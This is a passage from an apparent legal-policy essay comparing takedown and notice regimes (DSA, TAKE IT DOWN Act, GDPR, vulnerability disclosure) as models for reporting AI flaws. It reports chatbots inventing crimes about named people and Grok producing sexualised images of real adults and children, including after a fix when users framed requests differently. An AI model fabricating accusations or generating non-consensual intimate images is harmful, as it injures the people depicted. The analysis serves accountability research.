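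Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. He alleges that he first complained publicly in December 2023 and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His claim covers 22 answers that Google's AI gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss the case. She held that the letters could help prove actual malice if they identified the false statements and reached the responsible employees, and if those employees then did nothing. She distinguished *Walters* because the court in that case had seen evidence about the warnings, which she had not.

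The decision supports notice-and-blocking only modestly. On a motion to dismiss, Delaware judges ask whether a claim is possible, not whether it is probable, and Adams had not seen the letters. Google had accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not seek dismissal under Section 230. Adams even allowed Starbuck to rely on the AI's own statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, although the AI had made up crimes and may well have made up that number too.

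Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the particular people responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not show this, and Adams left the question for later. Copyright law largely avoids such arguments by requiring a host to name an agent for notices, and a law on AI flaws could do the same.

The 22 answers also show how hard it is to say what a notice should cover. The claim about the Capitol attack appears four times, so a table of blocked assertions might have stopped some repetitions. The fabrications in other answers included an ex-wife, an accusation by a nanny and a shooting. If the model first generated the shooting claim in October, a letter sent in August could not have listed it. Volokh's argument works best for a known falsehood. It is less clear whether a company that knows its model keeps generating false criminal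 allegations about one man also "knows" that the next allegation is false.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, describes a similar pattern. He says he complained to Google in May 2025 that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence. Google apologised privately, according to his complaint. An overview repeated the claim in June 2026, and another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed that month and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Keene has not yet proved any of this, and he too must show actual malice.

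Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have an easier case. It sued Google in March 2025 over a claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The media lawyer Bernie Rhodes told The Daily Upside (2025) that an ordinary company does not have to prove intent. Wolf River may therefore not need to show that Google ignored a notice. Google moved the case to federal court, and Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes Wolf River's July 2025 request to return it to state court as pending.

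### Accuracy complaints in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, regardless of fault or lost reputation. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, while Volokh's proposal sets no such deadline.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025. That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having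 murdered two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

A German court has gone further under ordinary liability rules. In 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary order against Google over an AI Overview that falsely associated two publishers with scams. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the overview had confused them with other companies. Google left the error in place after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter (ASIS International, 2026). Search engines usually have some protection because they link to other people's pages, but the court held Google directly responsible for the summary. If other courts agree, a notice will be useful as evidence but not required for liability.

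### Blocking one false statement

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require this of him, but a developer that receives a notice has to choose a way to fix the problem.

The crudest method is to filter the person's name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Other blocked names included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false bribery claim, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. A name filter is easy to build and stops nearly every answer that uses the name, including true answers and answers about other people who share it. However, it misses answers that identify Hood only by his office.

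An output classifier, a second model that checks each answer before the user sees it, can be more selective. It could allow the mayor's name but block any claim that he took bribes. Volokh expects such a filter to block some innocent mentions and miss some rewordings, but thinks it would still reduce the damage. Evidence from another field suggests that the drawbacks can be manageable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters against attempts to extract dangerous information, mainly about chemical weapons. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%. However, that filter covered a fairly stable subject, whereas a list of false accusations would grow with every valid notice.

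A developer can also use retrieval, in which the model searches for reliable documents and answers from them. This blocks very little output. After ChatGPT gained web search, it stopped calling Holmen a murderer, although noyb argued that the false data might remain in the system. But correct sources don't help if the model misreads them or confuses two people. Google's AI Overviews already draw on web pages, yet Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general. Keene says that an overview stated that he had received a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not mention one.

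The most thorough method in theory is to change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Current methods for removing particular knowledge, called "unlearning", often hide it instead of erasing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Storing the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, can also bring knowledge back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after this compression.

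Both experiments concerned material that the models had learned. A crime that a chatbot invented may never have appeared in its training data, so there may be no single memory to delete. If the developer instead removes true facts about the person, the model may have even less accurate information to use when somebody next asks about that person.

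## Notice and action under the EU Digital Services Act

American courts are still working out what a notice about a chatbot has to contain and which employee has to read it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, settles these questions in advance for material that users post online. EU lawyers call the procedure "notice and action" because a service can take a milder step than removal, such as showing a post to fewer people. The procedure covers anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, including terrorist videos and counterfeit handbags.

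The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places more duties on larger services. Every host must accept notices and explain its decisions. Online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' material to the public, must hear appeals too, unless they are small businesses. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the wider risks of their services. The European Commission supervises these largest services together with national regulators, who supervise the smaller ones alone. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

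### From notice to decision

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI tool to make a video of a finance minister recommending a fake investment, and posts it on a social network. Under Article 16, anyone who sees the video can send a notice, even if they are neither the minister nor a victim of the fraud. The notice should explain why the video is illegal, give its exact location, and include the viewer's name and email address and a statement that the viewer believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their names.

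Under the intermediary safe harbor in Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it must act "expeditiously" once it has "actual knowledge". A notice creates that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The minister's video would probably meet this test. A builder's complaint that a customer's bad review is defamatory might not, because the host would first have to find out how good the building work was.

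This improves on copyright law, under which a formally complete notice puts pressure on the host even when the claim is doubtful. A European host can leave a debatable item online without automatically losing its protection, although it still takes a risk if it misjudges which items are debatable. A similar test could work for AI flaws that an employee can check quickly, such as a wrong drug dose.

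The host must confirm that it received the notice, decide what to do in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it. If the host used software to help make the decision, it must disclose that.

### Reasons and appeals

If the host restricts the video, Article 17 requires it to give the swindler a statement of reasons. The statement has to describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation and the law or contract term the host relied on, and explain how to appeal. The same duty applies when a host closes an account or stops payments to a user.

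Under Article 20, both the person who reported content on an online platform and the person who posted it have at least six months to appeal to the platform, free of charge. The platform cannot leave the decision on the appeal entirely to software. A viewer who reported a video can therefore object if the platform leaves it up. The DMCA gives a rejected complainant no such appeal.

Either side can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator under Article 21. The service is free or nearly free for users. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user has to reimburse it only if the user clearly acted in bad faith. Unlike a counter-notice in the United States, this process does not require the user to give an opponent a home address or accept a court's jurisdiction. The body's decision does not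 bind the platform.

| Step | Who must act | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt of a notice | Every host | "Without undue delay" |
| Decide on the notice | Every host | "Timely" |
| Give reasons to the affected user | Every host | By the date the restriction starts |
| Decide an internal complaint | Online platform | "Timely" |
| Decide an outside dispute | Dispute body | 90 days, or up to 180 for a highly complex case |

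Only the dispute body has a deadline set in days. Companies must handle notices and internal complaints in a "timely" manner, which is as vague as the DMCA's "expeditiously" and makes it just as hard to tell when a company is late. A law on AI flaws could avoid part of this problem by setting a fixed deadline for the first reply and a flexible one for the repair.

### Priority for some senders, suspension for others

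Article 22 creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. A national regulator awards the status to bodies that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of platforms and work accurately. Individuals are not eligible, but an organisation such as a child protection hotline might be. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices. If one sends many inaccurate notices, the platform can tell the regulator, who may suspend or revoke the status.

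Giving priority to notices from trusted flaggers mainly saves time on triage. These notices can be wrong, and the platform still decides what to do about them. A similar status could help with reports of AI flaws. For example, if an association of hospital pharmacists has repeated a test 200 times, its report should not wait behind thousands of complaints about a chatbot's tone.

Under Article 23, a platform must warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices, then suspend the processing of their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the sender's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the sender's intentions. Suspension is a milder deterrent than a lawsuit and does not require proof that anyone lied. For AI, much would depend on what counts as unfounded. A developer that treated every report it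 failed to reproduce as unfounded could end up suspending honest people who had found an error that appears in only 3% of conversations.

### Eleven to twenty clicks

These rights are of little use if people cannot find the form for reporting content. In September 2024, one in three DSA complaints to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, concerned difficulty reporting illegal content, according to SCL's *Coimisiún na Meán reviews online platforms’ compliance with Digital Services Act* (2024). The regulator matters throughout the EU because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

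The best documented case is Meta's. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to contest moderation decisions. EUbusiness reports that the Commission also objected to "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. Meta denied that it had broken the law. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* states that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out.

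Under the changes described in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will fill in the web address and logged-in users' names, and will let people choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. It will remove messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files.

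The number of clicks could greatly affect how many people finish a report. If 10% of people gave up at each click, 81% would remain after two clicks, about 31% after 11 and 12% after 20. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody can yet measure the effect of Meta's new design. The case is better evidence about enforcement. Meta avoided a fine by committing to the changes, and *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes such commitments as the Commission's increasingly preferred way to resolve DSA cases. The changes are due almost three years after the proceedings began.

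They also leave other complaints open. Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) includes a complaint that users who recognised such advertisements lacked adequate tools to report them. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures, much like the imaginary video of the minister.

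In its preliminary findings of October 2025, the European Commission accused TikTok only of restricting researchers' access to data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), opened separate investigations into TikTok's and LinkedIn's reporting tools in December 2025. It suspects that both companies' designs lead people to think they are reporting illegal content when they are only reporting a breach of the company's terms. It is also examining whether people can report child sexual abuse material anonymously. Several other companies changed their forms after the regulator contacted them.

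Article 16 requires a company to make a decision and explain it when somebody reports illegal content through the Article 16 procedure, but a report under the company's own terms does not trigger those duties. Similarly, a user who presses the thumbs-down button beside a chatbot's answer may believe they are reporting a dangerous error, while the company is free to treat it as a product rating.

X also challenged how the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handled complaints, arguing that it was exceeding its powers. X lost in the Irish High Court in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

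### What the records reveal about decisions

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. This should be a much better source than the voluntary archive that copyright researchers had to rely on. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, and that the database's format did not fully suit what the platforms needed to report.

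Those results come from the first months of a new system, and the platforms may have improved since. A more lasting limitation is that each record contains the platform's description of its decision without the post itself, so an outsider can count how many posts a platform removed for fraud but cannot check whether they were fraudulent. The database also leaves out notices that the platform rejected, since a platform that does nothing to a post has no restriction to explain. A public register of AI flaws would need to include rejected reports as well, or outsiders could not see how often companies dismiss true ones.

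Dispute bodies look at individual posts. According to the Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. That figure includes cases in which the platform had not supplied the content for review.

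Neither figure measures how often platforms are wrong. People seldom pursue a dispute unless they strongly believe they are right, and a platform that fails to submit the disputed post can lose a case it might have won. The number of disputes is also tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of moderation decisions. Still, the rates show that many users who persist have a good case, so it is worthwhile to have an outside body hear appeals when a company rejects someone's report of an AI flaw.

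### Illegal items and systemic risks

A notice under Article 16 must concern "specific items of information" that the sender considers illegal. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader but apply only to the largest services. At least once a year, these services must assess "systemic risks" arising from their design, operation and use, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include the spread of illegal content, as well as harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, even if the material causing the harm is lawful.

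The Commission has applied these rules to product design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that the findings were "categorically false". The Commission made a similar accusation against Meta in July. It then objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. A feed can have this effect even if every video in it is legal. The effect is a tendency of the system, and in that respect it resembles an AI flaw more closely than a pirated film does.

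A user cannot start this process with a notice, though. The company writes its own risk assessment, an auditor reviews it, and the Commission decides whether to investigate. In the scam case, the Commission says that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports and that Meta failed to learn from experience. Meta can still contest that finding. If the Commission is right, a known problem lasted for years even though a rule required Meta to look for it.

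Under Article 40, outside researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large service's internal data to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or thinks access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers who meet fewer conditions, including those at non-profit groups, can ask for publicly accessible data.

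In practice, companies have resisted giving researchers access to data. By October 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings on researchers' access against four platforms, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. The finding against Meta was still unresolved in late November 2026, according to Stanciuc.

### Is a chatbot a host, a search engine or neither?

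The DSA's definition of hosting covers information "provided by, and at the request of," a user, so it fits a chatbot's answers as poorly as section 512 does. A user who publishes a conversation or offers a customised chatbot to the public comes closer to posting something on a platform. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), an analysis by two staff members of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, relies on features like these to conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid of platform and search engine.

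The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who wrote *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), had argued for this classification since 2023. The European Commission adopted it on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

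Much ChatGPT use involves no web search, and it is uncertain how far the designation covers those conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social network and not its messaging service. They also suggest that Article 34 could cover ordinary chat, because it requires a company to assess its service's "related systems", and the model that answers without searching could be one. This reading is plausible because the same model writes both kinds of answer, but the Commission has not yet had to apply it.

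Article 16 applies to hosts, and Articles 20 to 23 apply to online platforms. Designation as a search engine requires risk assessments, audits and data access, but not a notice form, an appeal or a dispute body. OpenAI could still owe the duties in those articles for the parts of ChatGPT that store and publish users' material. The designation gives a parent in the EU no right to a reply about an ordinary answer, unless a court reads the definition of hosting more broadly than its wording suggests.

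The Commission can examine a chatbot inside a social network as part of a platform it already supervises, as it has done with Grok over sexualised images. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source who said that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

### Which AI flaws a notice can reach

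Once somebody posts the video of the fake minister, it is a specific item with an address, and the platform has to deal with a notice about it whether a person or a model made it. The same is true of a chatbot's defamatory answer that a user publishes on Facebook. But in both cases the notice goes to the platform, and Article 16 does not require the platform to tell the developer of the AI tool. The tool can then produce another video or repeat the accusation a minute later.

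Notice and action does not cover the chatbot's error about children's medicine, even if somebody posts the answer, because a wrong dose is not illegal in itself. A platform may remove the post under its own rules if the post presents the dose as genuine advice, but a parent who posts the answer to warn others is probably doing something useful.

If the chatbot is ChatGPT, the rules on systemic risk may cover the error from January 2027, since they mention both public health and children. OpenAI would then have to consider dangerous medical answers in its assessment and act against serious risks. It still would not have to fix this error by any deadline or answer the parent who found it. One wrong dose in one language might also be too narrow to count as systemic, however serious it is for the families affected.

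A researcher could try to measure the error through Article 40. Public data would help little because most chatbot conversations are private, so the researcher would need approval to access internal records or would have to run new test conversations. Article 40 provides a route to data but does not require a company to keep the researcher's account open during such tests.

Articles 34 and 40 might not apply to the two rival models with the same error. These articles do not cover a model that has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU and is not part of a larger service that the Commission has designated. A finding about ChatGPT also would not require OpenAI to warn the rival models' developers.

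## Removing intimate images within 48 hours, and the Grok case

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. A limit in hours leaves much less room for argument than copyright law's "expeditiously" or the Digital Services Act's "timely". The Act covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are images made with AI or other software and which a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. It therefore applies to some AI output, but only after somebody has posted it.

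The criminal part of the Act took effect in May 2025. Anyone who knowingly publishes such an image of an adult can go to prison for up to two years, or up to three if the person shown is a child. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

### What a request contains

Only the person in the image, or someone they have authorised, can ask for its removal. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. They should add any information that would help the platform confirm this. They do not have to own the copyright or swear to anything under penalty of perjury.

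The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Platforms often find copies by hashing, which means computing a short code from the image and looking for other images with the same or a similar code. People can get past this check by editing the image, and Congress did not say whether a cropped copy counts as identical.

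The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' material, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. It does not apply to email, broadband providers or services that mostly offer material they select themselves.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Platforms that break it face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The duty carries its own penalty, so unlike the copyright safe harbor, it does not depend on what a court would otherwise make the platform pay.

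The Act has no counter-notice process. A platform does not have to notify the person who posted the image, hear an objection or restore an image it removed by mistake. The Act also lacks copyright law's penalty for false requests.

### Arguments about the deadline

Speed matters because most people see a post soon after it appears. Research cited in a 2024 study of X, described below, found that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. A platform that uses the full 48 hours may remove an image after most of the audience has seen it. Later removal still helps. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, writes that victims fear the images will appear whenever an employer or a new partner searches for their name.

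Pfefferkorn also criticizes the law, saying in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A moderator can see that a picture shows a naked person but usually cannot tell whether that person agreed to its publication. Even if the moderator thought a request had only a 5% chance of being genuine, refusing it would have an expected cost of about $2,650 if the FTC pursued every breach, while removing the picture would cost the platform almost nothing.

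She worries about false requests aimed at trans people, sex workers who published their own pictures, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, shares part of this concern. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) reports the group's view that the lack of safeguards against false complaints makes the law "highly susceptible to abuse".

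These are good objections to the lack of an appeal, but weaker objections to the deadline. Congress could have kept the 48-hour limit and let the poster object afterwards, with the image staying offline until someone reviewed the objection. How often people misuse the process is unknown, partly because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures about it.

Harlan and colleagues write that a planned change to British law will match the American limit of 48 hours. In February 2026, India cut its time limit for removing non-consensual intimate images from 24 hours to two. A two-hour limit could stop an image before it spreads widely, but it leaves little time for a person to review a doubtful request, especially at a small company at night. Platforms therefore have to rely more on software or on the requester's word.

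### The first months of enforcement

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to the heads of twelve companies about their new duties. The agency then opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour limit or have no removal process. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a report number and send victims status updates. In September the agency published instructions for victims whose requests had gone unanswered. It does not appear to have announced a penalty under the Act so far. Pfefferkorn expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X.

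The available checks cover reporting forms but not removal times. Indicator looked at 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to use. Bluesky, for example, placed the option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may well not have. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large platforms and found that most keep a reported image visible while they decide. The researchers also criticise platforms that hide the image only from the person who reported it.

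### Fifty test images on X

The best evidence about removal times predates the Act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and ran face and image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They created ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each. Posing as the women shown, they reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They then tracked the posts for 21 days.

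| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed in 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No penalty or notification |

Fifty posts are enough to show that the two channels worked differently. X removed all copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 copyright reports were closer to five independent tests. But even with only five tests in each group, the chance that all five removals would fall in the copyright group is 1 in 252 if the channel made no difference.

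The reason the channels differed is less clear. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the law behind copyright notices, which is plausible, since no federal law then required X to remove the other images. But the forms also differed. The copyright reports contained a longer statement, which the researchers added after a short one failed in a trial run. The nudity form asked for official identification, which may be easier for a real victim to provide than for an invented one. The study also covered only one company in one year, and its posts averaged about eight views, so it offers little evidence of how X treats an image that is spreading quickly.

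The copyright channel would probably work as well for people making false requests as it does for victims. The women who claimed to own the pictures did not exist, and the researchers had generated their addresses at random, but X accepted all 25 claims and suspended the accounts.

In a trial run, reporting one copy did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both. The 2025 Act requires platforms to look for identical copies, but it does not help a victim find edited versions or copies on other websites. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li says that survivors still have to search for the images, report them and start again when they reappear.

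No published study seems to have repeated the experiment since May 2026. Related evidence from Britain suggests that faster review does not guarantee better decisions. X agreed targets with the regulator, Ofcom, for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that X met the targets for speed, according to X's own first quarterly report, but that Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled the material.

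### What Grok did, and who responded

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It is available as a separate service and inside the social network X, where users can send it requests in public posts. In late 2025 X added Grok's image editing to its main interface. Users then began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Both numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, the group found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal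 attire", most of whom appeared to be women.

Musk initially joined in, replying "perfect" when Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini. As criticism grew, X said in early January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X was treating the problem as user misconduct, although the company could have changed the tool.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that takes reports of child abuse images, said that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 16 January, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X had said that Grok would stop undressing real people in images in places where this was illegal. The first change to the tool came within about eleven days of Ofcom first contacting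 X, and several weeks after the trend began.

After the change, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom ran its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom therefore did not have to rely on the company's description of the fix.

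Meanwhile, the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator opened one into X and xAI on 3 February. From 6 February, British law also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask for one. Sharing one or threatening to share one was already a crime.

In the United States, people depicted in the images sued xAI, and police arrested several users for making child abuse material with Grok. Mike Masnick writes on the website Techdirt that reports from X led to some of the arrests and that xAI sued one of its users in July 2026.

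Ofcom's case against X is still open. On 14 October 2026 the regulator said it was moving on to decide whether X had met its legal duties, and announced new restrictions on Grok. It dropped age checks for pornography from the investigation after X changed its systems, but is still investigating illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

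### Removing an image and changing the system

Suppose the American removal duty had already applied in January 2026, and a woman had found a nude picture Grok had made from her holiday photograph. She could have asked X to remove it, and X would have had two days to delete the picture and any identical copies. Meanwhile, another user could have asked Grok for the same thing in a different pose. That picture would not have been identical to the first, so she would have had to find it and send a second request. Removing three million images could require millions of such requests, while a single effective change to Grok would prevent new images.

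Many of the pictures would not have qualified for removal, because the Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that requires nudity or sexual conduct. That would usually exclude a picture of a woman in a bikini. A stranger who noticed that Grok would undress anyone could not have used the process either, because only the people shown can send a request. A report of that discovery would be a flaw report in the sense used for AI, but the Act does not require anyone to answer it.

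The distinction also affects which company has to act. X runs the social network and offers Grok to its users, so it is both the host and the deployer, while xAI is the developer. Harlan and colleagues note that the Act is unclear about companies that build image tools but do not host users' material.

British law has a similar gap. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. It generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user in a private conversation, though its rules on age checks apply if the picture is pornographic. Ofcom could investigate the same model inside X because people were sharing its pictures there.

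Changing a system has limits too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of more than 2,000 that they examined in detail, 96% targeted women. A website can stop offering these models, but it cannot remove them from the computers of people who already have them, so takedown is still necessary for the images they make.

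### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that undress people without their consent. Legislators added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, to the AI Act by amendment (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Unlike the American removal duty, the ban applies to the tool, so a victim does not have to find each picture before the law applies.

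The ban is easiest to apply to an app that only undresses people in photographs. A general assistant such as Grok edits photographs for many innocent reasons, and a filter that stops it from undressing people will sometimes block a swimwear advertisement or a medical picture. Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI challenged the law in court in July 2026. Masnick condemns nudification apps but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. His argument rests on the US First Amendment, so it does not carry over directly to Europe.

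Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. She argues that the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. When the new ban took effect, the Commission had been investigating X over Grok for more than ten months and had apparently not reached a final decision.

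## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Takedown rules apply to individual items of content, and a statute usually specifies who must act. Security researchers report faults in whole systems, and for most of the field's history no law has required vendors to respond. Researchers rely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. The finder or a coordinator sets the disclosure window, which is the time between the two.

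### From private report to public record

Suppose a student discovers that anyone can skip the password page of a popular home router. She privately reports the problem to the manufacturer, with steps to reproduce it. An engineer follows the steps, judges how serious the problem is and writes a fix, or patch. The manufacturer releases the patch as an update, and then either it or the student publishes a description of the problem so that owners know why they should install the update.

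If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several vendors use the same faulty code, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the problem is minor or its staff are busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors and plans a public Vulnerability Note. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC gives vendors the finder's name unless the finder objects. It also publishes vendors' statements, including those that dispute the finding, but vendors can't veto publication.

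Many vulnerabilities also receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A company's security staff, its suppliers and its scanning software can all use this number to identify the same weakness. Many vendors can assign numbers for their own products. CERT/CC prefers that they do, but it assigns the number itself if a vendor declines in a case it is coordinating.

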